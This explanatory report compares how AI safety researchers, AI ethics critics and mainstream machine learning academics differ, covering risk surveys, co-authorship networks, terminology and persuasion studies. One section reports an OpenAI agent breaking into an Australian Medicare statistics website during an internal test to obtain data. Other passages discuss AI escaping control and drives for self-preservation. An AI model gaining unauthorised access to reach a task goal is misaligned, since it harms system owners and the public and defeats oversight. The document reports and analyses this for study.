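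The summit guests' answers can be compared only roughly with the answers to Grace's 100-year question. Both groups estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment, and the median was 25% among the guests and 5% among Grace's respondents. The summit's question covered a period about a quarter shorter, which should have lowered its figure. But the guests answered more than two years later, after much progress in AI, and nobody knows how much Grace's respondents would have changed their estimates by then. The fivefold gap may come partly from the date and partly from who attended the summit.

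These surveys asked different questions, so their figures can't be compared directly. The UCL survey's 3.4% and Grace's 5% measure different things, because one is a share of people and the other is a probability. The Delphi study's 21.5% and the summit's 25% concern different outcomes, one a $100 billion loss and the other the end of humanity. Field's survey of 111 experts, on how people's beliefs about AI fit together, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, whose panel made its predictions in May and June 2026, used different questions again.

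The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these surveys reports a probability of existential catastrophe for the ethics critics who publish at FAccT or AIES. Those critics' public statements make their priorities clear, but not their probability estimates. A critic who objects to talk of extinction might privately put its probability at zero, or at 5% like the median machine learning researcher.

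## Do the groups work together and cite one another?

Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field, and most of their papers don't refer to the other field. However, the best-known figures overstate this separation. Nobody appears to have counted how often the two fields cite each other, or how often mainstream machine learning academics cite either.

### How Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authors

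Most of the evidence on collaboration comes from Roytburg and Miller, who began with 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the series cover machine learning or language research in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available.

They reduced this collection to a network of authors in four steps:

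1. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept the roughly 11,800 papers that matched at least one.
2. The keywords let in too many irrelevant papers. In a trial on papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the false-positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and reject papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Two human checkers each agreed with the model on more than 90% of a sample of 120 papers.
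3. They gave each paper a score of *s* / (*s* + *e*), where *s* is the number of safety keywords it matched and *e* the number of ethics keywords. A score of 1 made it a pure safety paper (2,874 papers) and 0 a pure ethics paper (2,959). Anything in between was mixed (609).
4. They scored authors in the same way across all their papers, dropped everyone with only one paper, and linked any two people who had written a paper together. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328, or 51%, mixed.

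### Calculating homophily

Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen work on safety, and each has written a paper with each of the others. Dee, Eli and Fay work on ethics. Eli has written with both Dee and Fay, and Chen has written one paper with Dee. The network has three safety links, two ethics links and one link across the divide, so its homophily is

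(3 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 83%.

Three of the four links involving a safety researcher (75%) are with another safety researcher. For ethics researchers, two of three links (67%) are within their own group.

| | Toy network | Roytburg and Miller's author network |
|---|---|---|
| All links | 83% | 83.1% |
| Links involving a safety author | 75% | 73.5% |
| Links involving an ethics author | 67% | 68.2% |

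Six people can form 15 pairs, and only six of those pairs share a field. If these people had chosen partners without regard to field, about 40% of the links would have been between people in the same field. Roytburg and Miller made a similar comparison by randomly shuffling the group labels among the authors they studied, and the shuffled labels almost never produced a same-group share as high as 83.1%.

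### How half the authors can be "mixed"

Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but their definitions rule this out. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. Without the mixed authors, every collaboration would have been within one group, and homophily would have been 100%.

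Roytburg and Miller almost certainly put each mixed author in either the safety or the ethics group, presumably whichever the person's keywords favoured, but they don't state the rule. Their figures fit a network with only two groups, in which the percentages for safety and ethics determine the overall percentage, and 73.5% and 68.2% give exactly 83.1%. The same calculation works, within rounding, for their results after removing the best-connected authors.

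This explains how high homophily can coexist with so many mixed authors. Someone with nine papers on jailbreaks and one on biased hiring software counts as mixed, but leans towards safety and probably writes mostly with other safety researchers. An incidental keyword can also make an author count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller list "testing" and "validation" as safety keywords, and "transparency" and "human-in-the-loop" as ethics keywords. The 83.1% therefore means about five in six links join people who lean the same way, a weaker result than the one Roytburg and Miller report.

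Even that result follows partly from the method, because the labels and the co-authorship links come from the same papers. Two people who have only published together get the same label whatever they work on. Shuffling the labels removes this connection, so comparing the real labels with shuffled ones makes the fields look more divided than they are. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers written without the co-author in question.

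Other choices could have raised or lowered the figure. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, so their network omits safety researchers who publish only on the Alignment Forum. Those researchers may have even less contact with ethics researchers. The study's safety keywords also cover robustness and explainability, which many mainstream academics study without an interest in loss of control. Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications and found close agreement on which papers were about ethics, but their own definition of safety was narrower.

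### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller also measured how much contact between the fields depends on a few people. They paired safety authors with ethics authors and found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each pair. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1% on 58.0%. In the abstract, they describe this as 5% of *papers* supplying more than 85% of the connections, but the results table is about authors.

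With shuffled labels, the figures were still 86.4% and 52.9%. Prolific authors lie on most of the short routes between any two people in the network, whatever their fields. The apparent fragility therefore mainly reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general and is only weak evidence of a split between safety and ethics.

The appendix complicates the idea of two close-knit camps. It reports how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five links can connect:

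| Pair of authors | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 23.6% |
| Safety and ethics | 16.9% |
| Ethics and ethics | 15.0% |

If the field labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of the safety–ethics pairs would have been connected, so the two fields are somewhat separate. But two ethics authors were slightly less likely to be connected than an ethics author and a safety author. Ethics researchers include lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, who may have little reason to write together. When connections of up to seven links were counted, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs shrank to one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance.

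### Where mainstream academics come in

Roytburg and Miller's network includes only papers about safety or ethics, so it can't be used to measure how often either group writes with mainstream academics. The closest substitute is evidence on where people publish. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers (1,213). Hardly any safety papers appeared at the ethics conferences.

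Ethics researchers have also been publishing more at general conferences. The share of ethics papers published at ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are therefore more likely to meet at NeurIPS than at FAccT, though attending the same conference doesn't mean they read each other's work.

Some research that concerns both fields is presented as belonging to only one. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training, both meant to make models less harmful, can harm speakers of African American English and other racialised users. The researchers presented this harm as an ethics problem, even though it is a side effect of safety methods. Across 254 papers focused on race, only three abstracts described the harm in safety terms. Silva and Oduro's rules usually classified work on social bias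 as ethics, but the rules can't explain that result because Silva and Oduro recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately.

### Shared topics, separate conversations

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of papers, rather than their coauthors, in 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, all published by July 2025. Words common in the ethics papers but almost absent from the safety papers concerned injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and recourse (a way to challenge or change a decision). Words distinctive of the safety papers concerned catastrophes, backdoor attacks and inputs unlike the training data.

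The most noticeable overlap was in research on human values. Ethics researchers develop ways to find out what different people value, and safety researchers train models on human demonstrations and feedback. Both groups then have to work out how to make a system follow what they have learned.

To see whether the fields were converging, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned the papers' text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. They compared pairs of papers by cosine similarity,

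cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Average similarity between the fields rose over the years, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Both fields also took up large language models during this period, which would make their abstracts more similar even if their questions stayed different.

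A revised version of the paper used a language model to search the full text of 3,536 ethics and safety papers for any reference to the other field. The model found none in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. It also rated how seriously each paper discussed the other field's positions and how far the paper combined the concerns of both fields.

| Treatment of the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
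|---|---|---|
| Little or no discussion ("disengagement") | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Concerns of both fields, without debate between them | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Debate and an attempt to connect the two | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Rejection of the other field's approach | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their figures can't show intent. Someone writing about how robots explore a room safely has no obvious reason to mention discrimination. The safety collection is also broad enough to include a paper on a faster way to generate images. A useful comparison would be how often researchers in two neighbouring fields that get along well refer to each other.

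The ratings are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, and their agreement with the model was initially modest, at 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combining concerns, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after the two researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

Open hostility was rare. Only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers rejected the other side's approach, and their tone was far milder than the public exchanges over the 2023 pause letter. Most papers did not engage with the other side. Among the 163 that did, a second language model classed only 1.4% of the positions taken on particular risks and remedies as outright rejections.

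### The missing citation counts

No one seems to have counted how often safety and ethics papers cite one another, or how often safety and general machine learning papers do. Such a count would be much stronger evidence than a mention of a field somewhere in a paper, but some studies give partial evidence.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project at Georgetown University, examined about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. According to its report, *The state of global AI safety research*, the articles were cited 33 times each on average, compared with 16 times for AI articles in general. ETO counted work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias as safety research, so the average covers both fields. It also doesn't show who cited the articles, and researchers who cited only one another could produce the same number.

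*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) examines an overlap between AI safety and older research. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during alignment training, and language researchers have long built metrics that also judge the quality of text. In reward-model papers, 62% of citations went to work less than two years old, compared with 47% in papers on evaluation metrics. This is consistent with the suspicion that reward-model researchers overlook earlier work, but a young field also has less old work of its own to cite.

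### Effective altruist money and networks

Critics often attribute the separation to how effective altruists built the safety field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe four ways members developed and spread their ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed's work also stresses how widely these people are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, this gives them continuing influence on the debate about AI.

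Ethics critics say this network's ties to effective altruism and longtermism produced an ideologically uniform field that excluded outsiders, a charge summarised in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Silva and Oduro go further, citing work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics. They argue that the movement neglects anti-Black racism because of those roots.

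*Studying People to Study AI* also reports that safety researchers have responded by taking up governance and the safety of whole systems, including the people who operate them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that treating all safety researchers as committed longtermists is an oversimplification, and warn against assuming that the field's founders had bad intentions. The history of an idea might help explain which harms researchers overlook, but it can't establish whether a capable AI system would resist being shut down.

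Funding records only partly support the explanation that donors control the research agenda through grants. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors put about $268 million into safety startups. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in grants, yet it attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as that amount would predict. If grants set the agenda, attention should have followed the money more closely. But companies fund much interpretability research themselves, and grant records would miss that spending.

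Donor funding alone also doesn't explain the timing well. Safety papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models an obvious subject for any machine learning academic. Effective altruist money had already been available for years, so it probably explains more about who worked on safety in 2020 than about who joined later.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that there are few comparable studies of the ethics critics' networks, so it is impossible to say whether these critics are any less alike in outlook or less dependent on sympathetic funders.

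### Employers

Ethics critics also suspect that AI companies define safety in ways that suit them. Silva and Oduro point to leading developers' policies on which dangers would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. These policies typically cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most don't include racial discrimination, although Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and one from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, covers discriminatory outcomes. Silva and Oduro argue that these policies determine which tests people build, and that the tests affect which research gets funded and published. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

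Companies produce influential research. Universities such as Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the largest producers of safety articles in ETO's data, but Google produced the largest number of highly cited ones. Across AI research, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) links funding from large technology companies to more citations, greater insularity and a stronger preference for recent work.

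Where researchers work may affect whom they collaborate with more than what they believe about extinction. University and industry researchers gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%, in Grace's 2023 survey. But after Google forced out Gebru and Mitchell, ethics researchers had good reason to avoid working at AI companies, where many safety researchers are.

### Academic rewards and publishing on forums

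Machine learning conferences favour results that researchers can measure automatically, and safety researchers have adapted to this more than ethics researchers have. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics and 1% included studies of people, compared with 69% and 11% of ethics papers. Someone who interviews benefit claimants and someone who measures activity inside a neural network would struggle to write a paper together that satisfied reviewers in both fields.

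The methods gap also underlies a complaint about ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. To an engineer, a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague to build into a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention cruder versions, in which people dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers" or their problems as "non-technical". Most ethics papers appear at technical conferences, so the "non-technical" charge is hard to defend.

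Many safety researchers avoid academic publishing altogether. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. Posting on a forum is quick, which matters when a model may be out of date within months. But a university lecturer usually needs peer-reviewed papers to win promotion, so a joint project that ends in a forum post does little for the lecturer's career.

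Independent checking may suffer too. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of ten alignment papers had independent verification. Allowing for chance, the true share of alignment papers with verification could be as high as 28%. Only one person coded the papers, and the pilot had no matching sample of ethics or mainstream papers, which might be verified just as rarely.

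These explanations overlap because a researcher's funder, employer and place of publication tend to go together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the effect of funding an open question. A study could separate the causes by following researchers who change employer or funder and checking whether their co-authors and topics also change.

### Attempts to bring the fields together

The most direct attempt to bring safety and ethics researchers together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference, in 2026. They welcomed the association's purpose but noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

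They proposed conference tracks that would require technical and social scientists to co-author papers, with reviewers from both fields. They also wanted shared tests, such as one that a model could pass only if it both resisted jailbreaks and treated different groups of people fairly. Such a test would reveal conflicts between the two aims that separate tests miss.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious about merging communities. They think separate groups may explore more ideas, and they recommend starting with problems that neither field can solve alone. One is that safeguards can interfere with each other. For example, methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, so ethics researchers may see a new harm in a change that safety researchers count as an improvement. Another is that AI systems that are safe individually might still fail when many of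 them interact. Only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged majority dealt with this second problem.

Attempts to connect the two fields concentrate on a few subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 59 papers as real attempts, of which about 30% dealt with moral reasoning and human values and none dealt with making models robust against attack. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers in this group discussed public oversight, compared with one of the 21 ethics papers, although accountability is one of the ethics critics' main subjects.

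## How much of the gap comes from words and unfamiliar ideas?

Researchers who write mainly for their own field tend to develop their own vocabulary. Safety researchers, ethics critics and mainstream academics use several of the same important terms differently, so some of their disagreements shrink once each group explains what it means. Severin Field's survey of AI experts also led to the suggestion that many sceptics doubt the risk because they don't know the safety literature, but this is much harder to show.

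### "Safety", "alignment", "AGI" and "existential risk"

"Safety" has the widest range of meanings. A mainstream academic might call a self-driving car safe if it rarely crashes, and a company might call a chatbot safe if it refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Safety researchers also want to know whether people could still stop a far more capable system. These different meanings affect counts of safety papers, since the Emerging Technology Observatory's count includes work on gender bias and Silva and Oduro's count mostly doesn't.

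Field defines "alignment" broadly, as getting AI systems to "reliably pursue human values and interests". Other researchers mean only that a system does what its designers or users intend. Suppose an employer uses a program to find the lowest wage each worker will accept. If the program does this well, it is aligned in the narrow sense, but many people would say it is not aligned in the broad sense. Two researchers who use different definitions could agree about everything the program does and still disagree about whether it is aligned.

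Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a machine must be. Müller and Bostrom's definition only required machines to match a typical person in most jobs. Field's required them to outdo the best human scientists, and only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce such machines. Other people associate AGI with consciousness. One of Field's respondents thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AGI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Safety researchers could agree that this is a misconception and still be just as worried.

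Many people use "existential risk" to mean only extinction. The wider definition also covers a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one. An ethics critic who studies how surveillance strengthens authoritarian governments may therefore be working on a possible existential risk without calling it one.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also worked with Gyevnár on the comparison of the safety and ethics literatures, developed this last point in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, and the standard example is a superintelligent system that escapes control and overpowers humanity. An accumulative catastrophe builds up over years through harms that are each survivable, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.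 These harms reinforce one another and weaken institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Let *p* be the chance of a severe shock, such as a war or pandemic, in any one year, and *q* the chance that society never recovers from it. The risk of permanent collapse over 50 years is

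1 − (1 − *pq*)⁵⁰.

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 0.25%. If AI-driven fraud, propaganda and unemployment have raised *q* to 1 in 10, the risk is about 22%. No AI system causes the final shock in this example, so two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether to call the collapse an AI catastrophe. Grace's survey respondents, who estimated the chance of AI advances "causing" extinction or disempowerment, may also have disagreed about whether such cases count.

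Kasirzadeh's distinction expands existential risk to include many of the ethics critics' subjects. Some experts already think about catastrophe this way. One of Field's respondents complained that people attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI and overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

However, the distinction doesn't show that a gradual catastrophe is likely. Societies have recovered from terrible wars and epidemics, and people often regulate a growing harm or adapt to it. Better definitions can't settle whether AI's harms would build up faster than people could repair them, because that is a question about causes.

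### "Near-term" and "long-term"

People often sort AI's dangers into near-term ones, which they assign to ethics, and long-term ones, which they assign to safety. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticised this habit in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that the two labels run together four separate questions:

- Does the problem involve today's AI or much more advanced systems?
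- Will the consequences be mostly immediate, or will they last for generations?
- How certain or speculative is the problem?
- How extreme could the harm be?

An AI risk can be both near-term and long-term. A government that uses face recognition to crush dissent relies on existing technology, and researchers can document what it does, so calling this a long-term issue makes it sound too speculative. But the consequences could be extreme and could outlast everyone now alive, and calling it a near-term issue hides that long-run importance.

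Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that the labels would make each group misread the other's priorities, and that subjects in between would get too little attention. Conitzer and Russell later made a similar objection to equating ethics with the present and safety with the future. Answering the four questions separately removes one source of confusion, but two researchers who give the same answers may still disagree about which problem to work on first.

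### One breach in three vocabularies

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

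OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs. Staff there noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The following invented descriptions illustrate the vocabulary that members of each of the three groups might use for these events.

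- Mainstream academic: "The agent had learned to finish tasks and generalised badly to a case where the data was off limits. The test environment didn't enforce permissions, and the server had a security flaw."
- AI safety researcher: "The agent was misaligned. It gained unauthorised access as a means to its goal, and human oversight missed this for almost two months. A more capable agent might have covered its tracks."
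- AI ethics critic: "A company ran an experiment on the open internet without adequate safeguards and exposed a public service to the risk. It told the agency almost three months later, and Australians had no say."

These descriptions are compatible. "Generalised badly" and "misaligned" can describe the same behaviour, and the safety researcher and the ethics critic could both accept that the server was insecure.

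The public argument over the word "misaligned" was also largely about terminology. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, called the term "a bit disingenuous, because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But a system that has learned to overcome obstacles and so treats a security barrier as one more obstacle is close to a textbook case of misalignment. McKay and a safety researcher could explain the breach in the same way, but they would differ over whether the word makes the company sound less responsible.

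"Rogue" and similar words are harder to assess because they can imply a factual claim. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* says the model acted "of its own volition". This could mean only that no one told the model to break in, which fits OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology for models that accessed government websites without authorisation. It could also mean that the model had wishes of its own, which many researchers would dispute. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* advises journalists to avoid language that makes machines seem more human than they are.

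Differences in wording can still have practical consequences. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an AI agent can't legally hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company behind it was at fault. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that if investigators of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face focus on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions, they may end up building the company's defence for it.

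Other disagreements about the Medicare breach would remain whatever words people used. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have stopped this agent, but a company that sells agents to do research online can't keep them all offline. People who disagree about whether other safeguards will keep working as agents become more capable are disagreeing about forecasts and causes.

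Responsibility is a separate matter. Walsh wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI. In *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall quotes Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University, who urged governments to improve their security but thought the AI companies alone should bear responsibility. His two positions are consistent, since a government can protect itself without being to blame for the danger. Walsh's response also shows that people don't fit neatly into the three vocabularies, since he is an academic AI researcher but spoke mainly about corporate accountability.

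### Field's survey of 111 experts

The survey behind the claim about unfamiliarity was small. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students and some 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% replied. Field ran the survey during ERA, an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge that funded the work, and recruited most of the safety researchers from the fellowship.

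Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people, perhaps because some respondents skipped the question. Eight of the 86 would be safety researchers, though the safety group's average answers are all consistent with just seven people.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

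| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
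| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

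Field found the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" outlooks by looking for beliefs that people tended to hold together. In the "uncontrollable agent" outlook, people who believed that AI would develop drives for self-preservation also tended to be concerned about catastrophe.

These are clusters of beliefs, and many people hold some from each. For example, 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a risk is exaggerated and that it still deserves some concern.

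In the table, safety researchers and academics were only 0.36 points apart on whether drives for self-preservation would emerge, which could easily be due to chance with so few safety researchers. They were 1.64 points apart on whether people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 1.70 points apart on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. The statement about turning AIs off contains no technical terms, so confusion over jargon probably doesn't explain that gap. Many of the academics seem to have accepted that AIs might resist being shut down but doubted that the AIs would succeed.

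### Who had heard of instrumental convergence?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. In the body of the paper, Field reports that 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but mistakenly describes this in the abstract as the share who "had heard of" it.

In the paper's table of unfamiliar concepts, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, and the share who had heard of it must be higher, because the 63% includes people who knew the name. Among academics, 70% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

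Many respondents were unfamiliar with other specialist terms too. About 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, although many of them use the method. People can know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% accepted one of its main predictions, that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

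### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried on average. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

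Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research, and describes the link between the two as strong. The main example in the text is a modest correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

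Some of the link comes from the safety researchers, who know the terms from their work. The percentages imply that 20 to 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and that three or four of them thought people could always turn AIs off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with that statement, because their average score on it was only 1.29. If all seven were familiar with the term, removing them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still only about half the figure for less familiar respondents, so the safety researchers don't explain the whole difference.

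Reading about AI safety might make people worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Something else could also cause both the familiarity and the worry. For example, someone who joins a safety fellowship learns the field's vocabulary and makes friends who share its concerns.

Some sceptics know the arguments well, so ignorance can't explain their views. LeCun debated whether machines would seek power with Russell and Bengio in 2019 and remained unconvinced. In Field's sample, 29% of those more familiar with instrumental convergence still expected AIs to have no goals of their own.

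A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that concern about AI might come from not understanding how today's systems work. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others, and safety researchers struggled particularly with its harder concepts. Both arguments assume that anyone who learned more would agree with the person making them.

One misunderstanding does appear in the written answers. A respondent dismissed catastrophic risk partly because large language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about such models. The two might disagree less if they first specified which systems they meant.

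### Interviews, readings and a public talk

If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments for concern, hearing those arguments should change many minds. Experiments that present the arguments to people test this more directly than correlations do.

In March 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. Field later transcribed 42 of the interviews, used a language model to extract the main objections, and turned the top nine into the survey's statements. The objections came from people who had just heard the case for concern, though an interview captures only first reactions.

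Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred material written by other machine learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This suggests that presentation affects whether researchers engage with the subject, though they can find an article readable without believing it.

Field directly tested the effect of reading. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology. Stuart Russell explained the alignment problem, Bill Joy focused on the dangers of several technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner described a dramatic near future. The fourth passage, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

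Respondents liked Russell's passage best. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the change was not statistically significant for any passage or overall. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and few people change their view of their own discipline in that time. The result counts against the idea that a quick explanation would win over most sceptics, but it doesn't show what a month of careful study would do.

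A longer presentation had a larger effect on a very different audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

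Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they had already heard or read about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (percentage points) |
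|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. It is clearer overall that newcomers changed their estimates the most and that most people who already knew the arguments kept theirs.

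People who were new to the arguments became more worried when they heard them, which partly supports the idea that unfamiliarity matters. But before the event, attendees' familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with their risk estimates. By the end, the less familiar attendees tended to give higher estimates, the reverse of the pattern in Field's survey.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers. The event also had no comparison group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they learned something, and others because they had just heard a skilled advocate or felt social pressure. A talk by an informed sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates.

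## How much of the gap comes from values and standards of proof?

Two researchers can agree on every definition, read the same papers and still disagree about what to do. They may care about different people, or one may want stronger evidence before acting. These disagreements are easy to confuse because either can lead someone to conclude that today's problems should come first.

### Future lives, present victims and the right to decide

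Longtermists think lives count equally no matter when they are lived. Future people could greatly outnumber those alive today, but none of them would live if humanity went extinct. On this view, slightly lowering the chance of extinction could be worth more than a large benefit to people now. Critics reply that an institution that harms living people wrongs them, but nobody is wronged by never being born.

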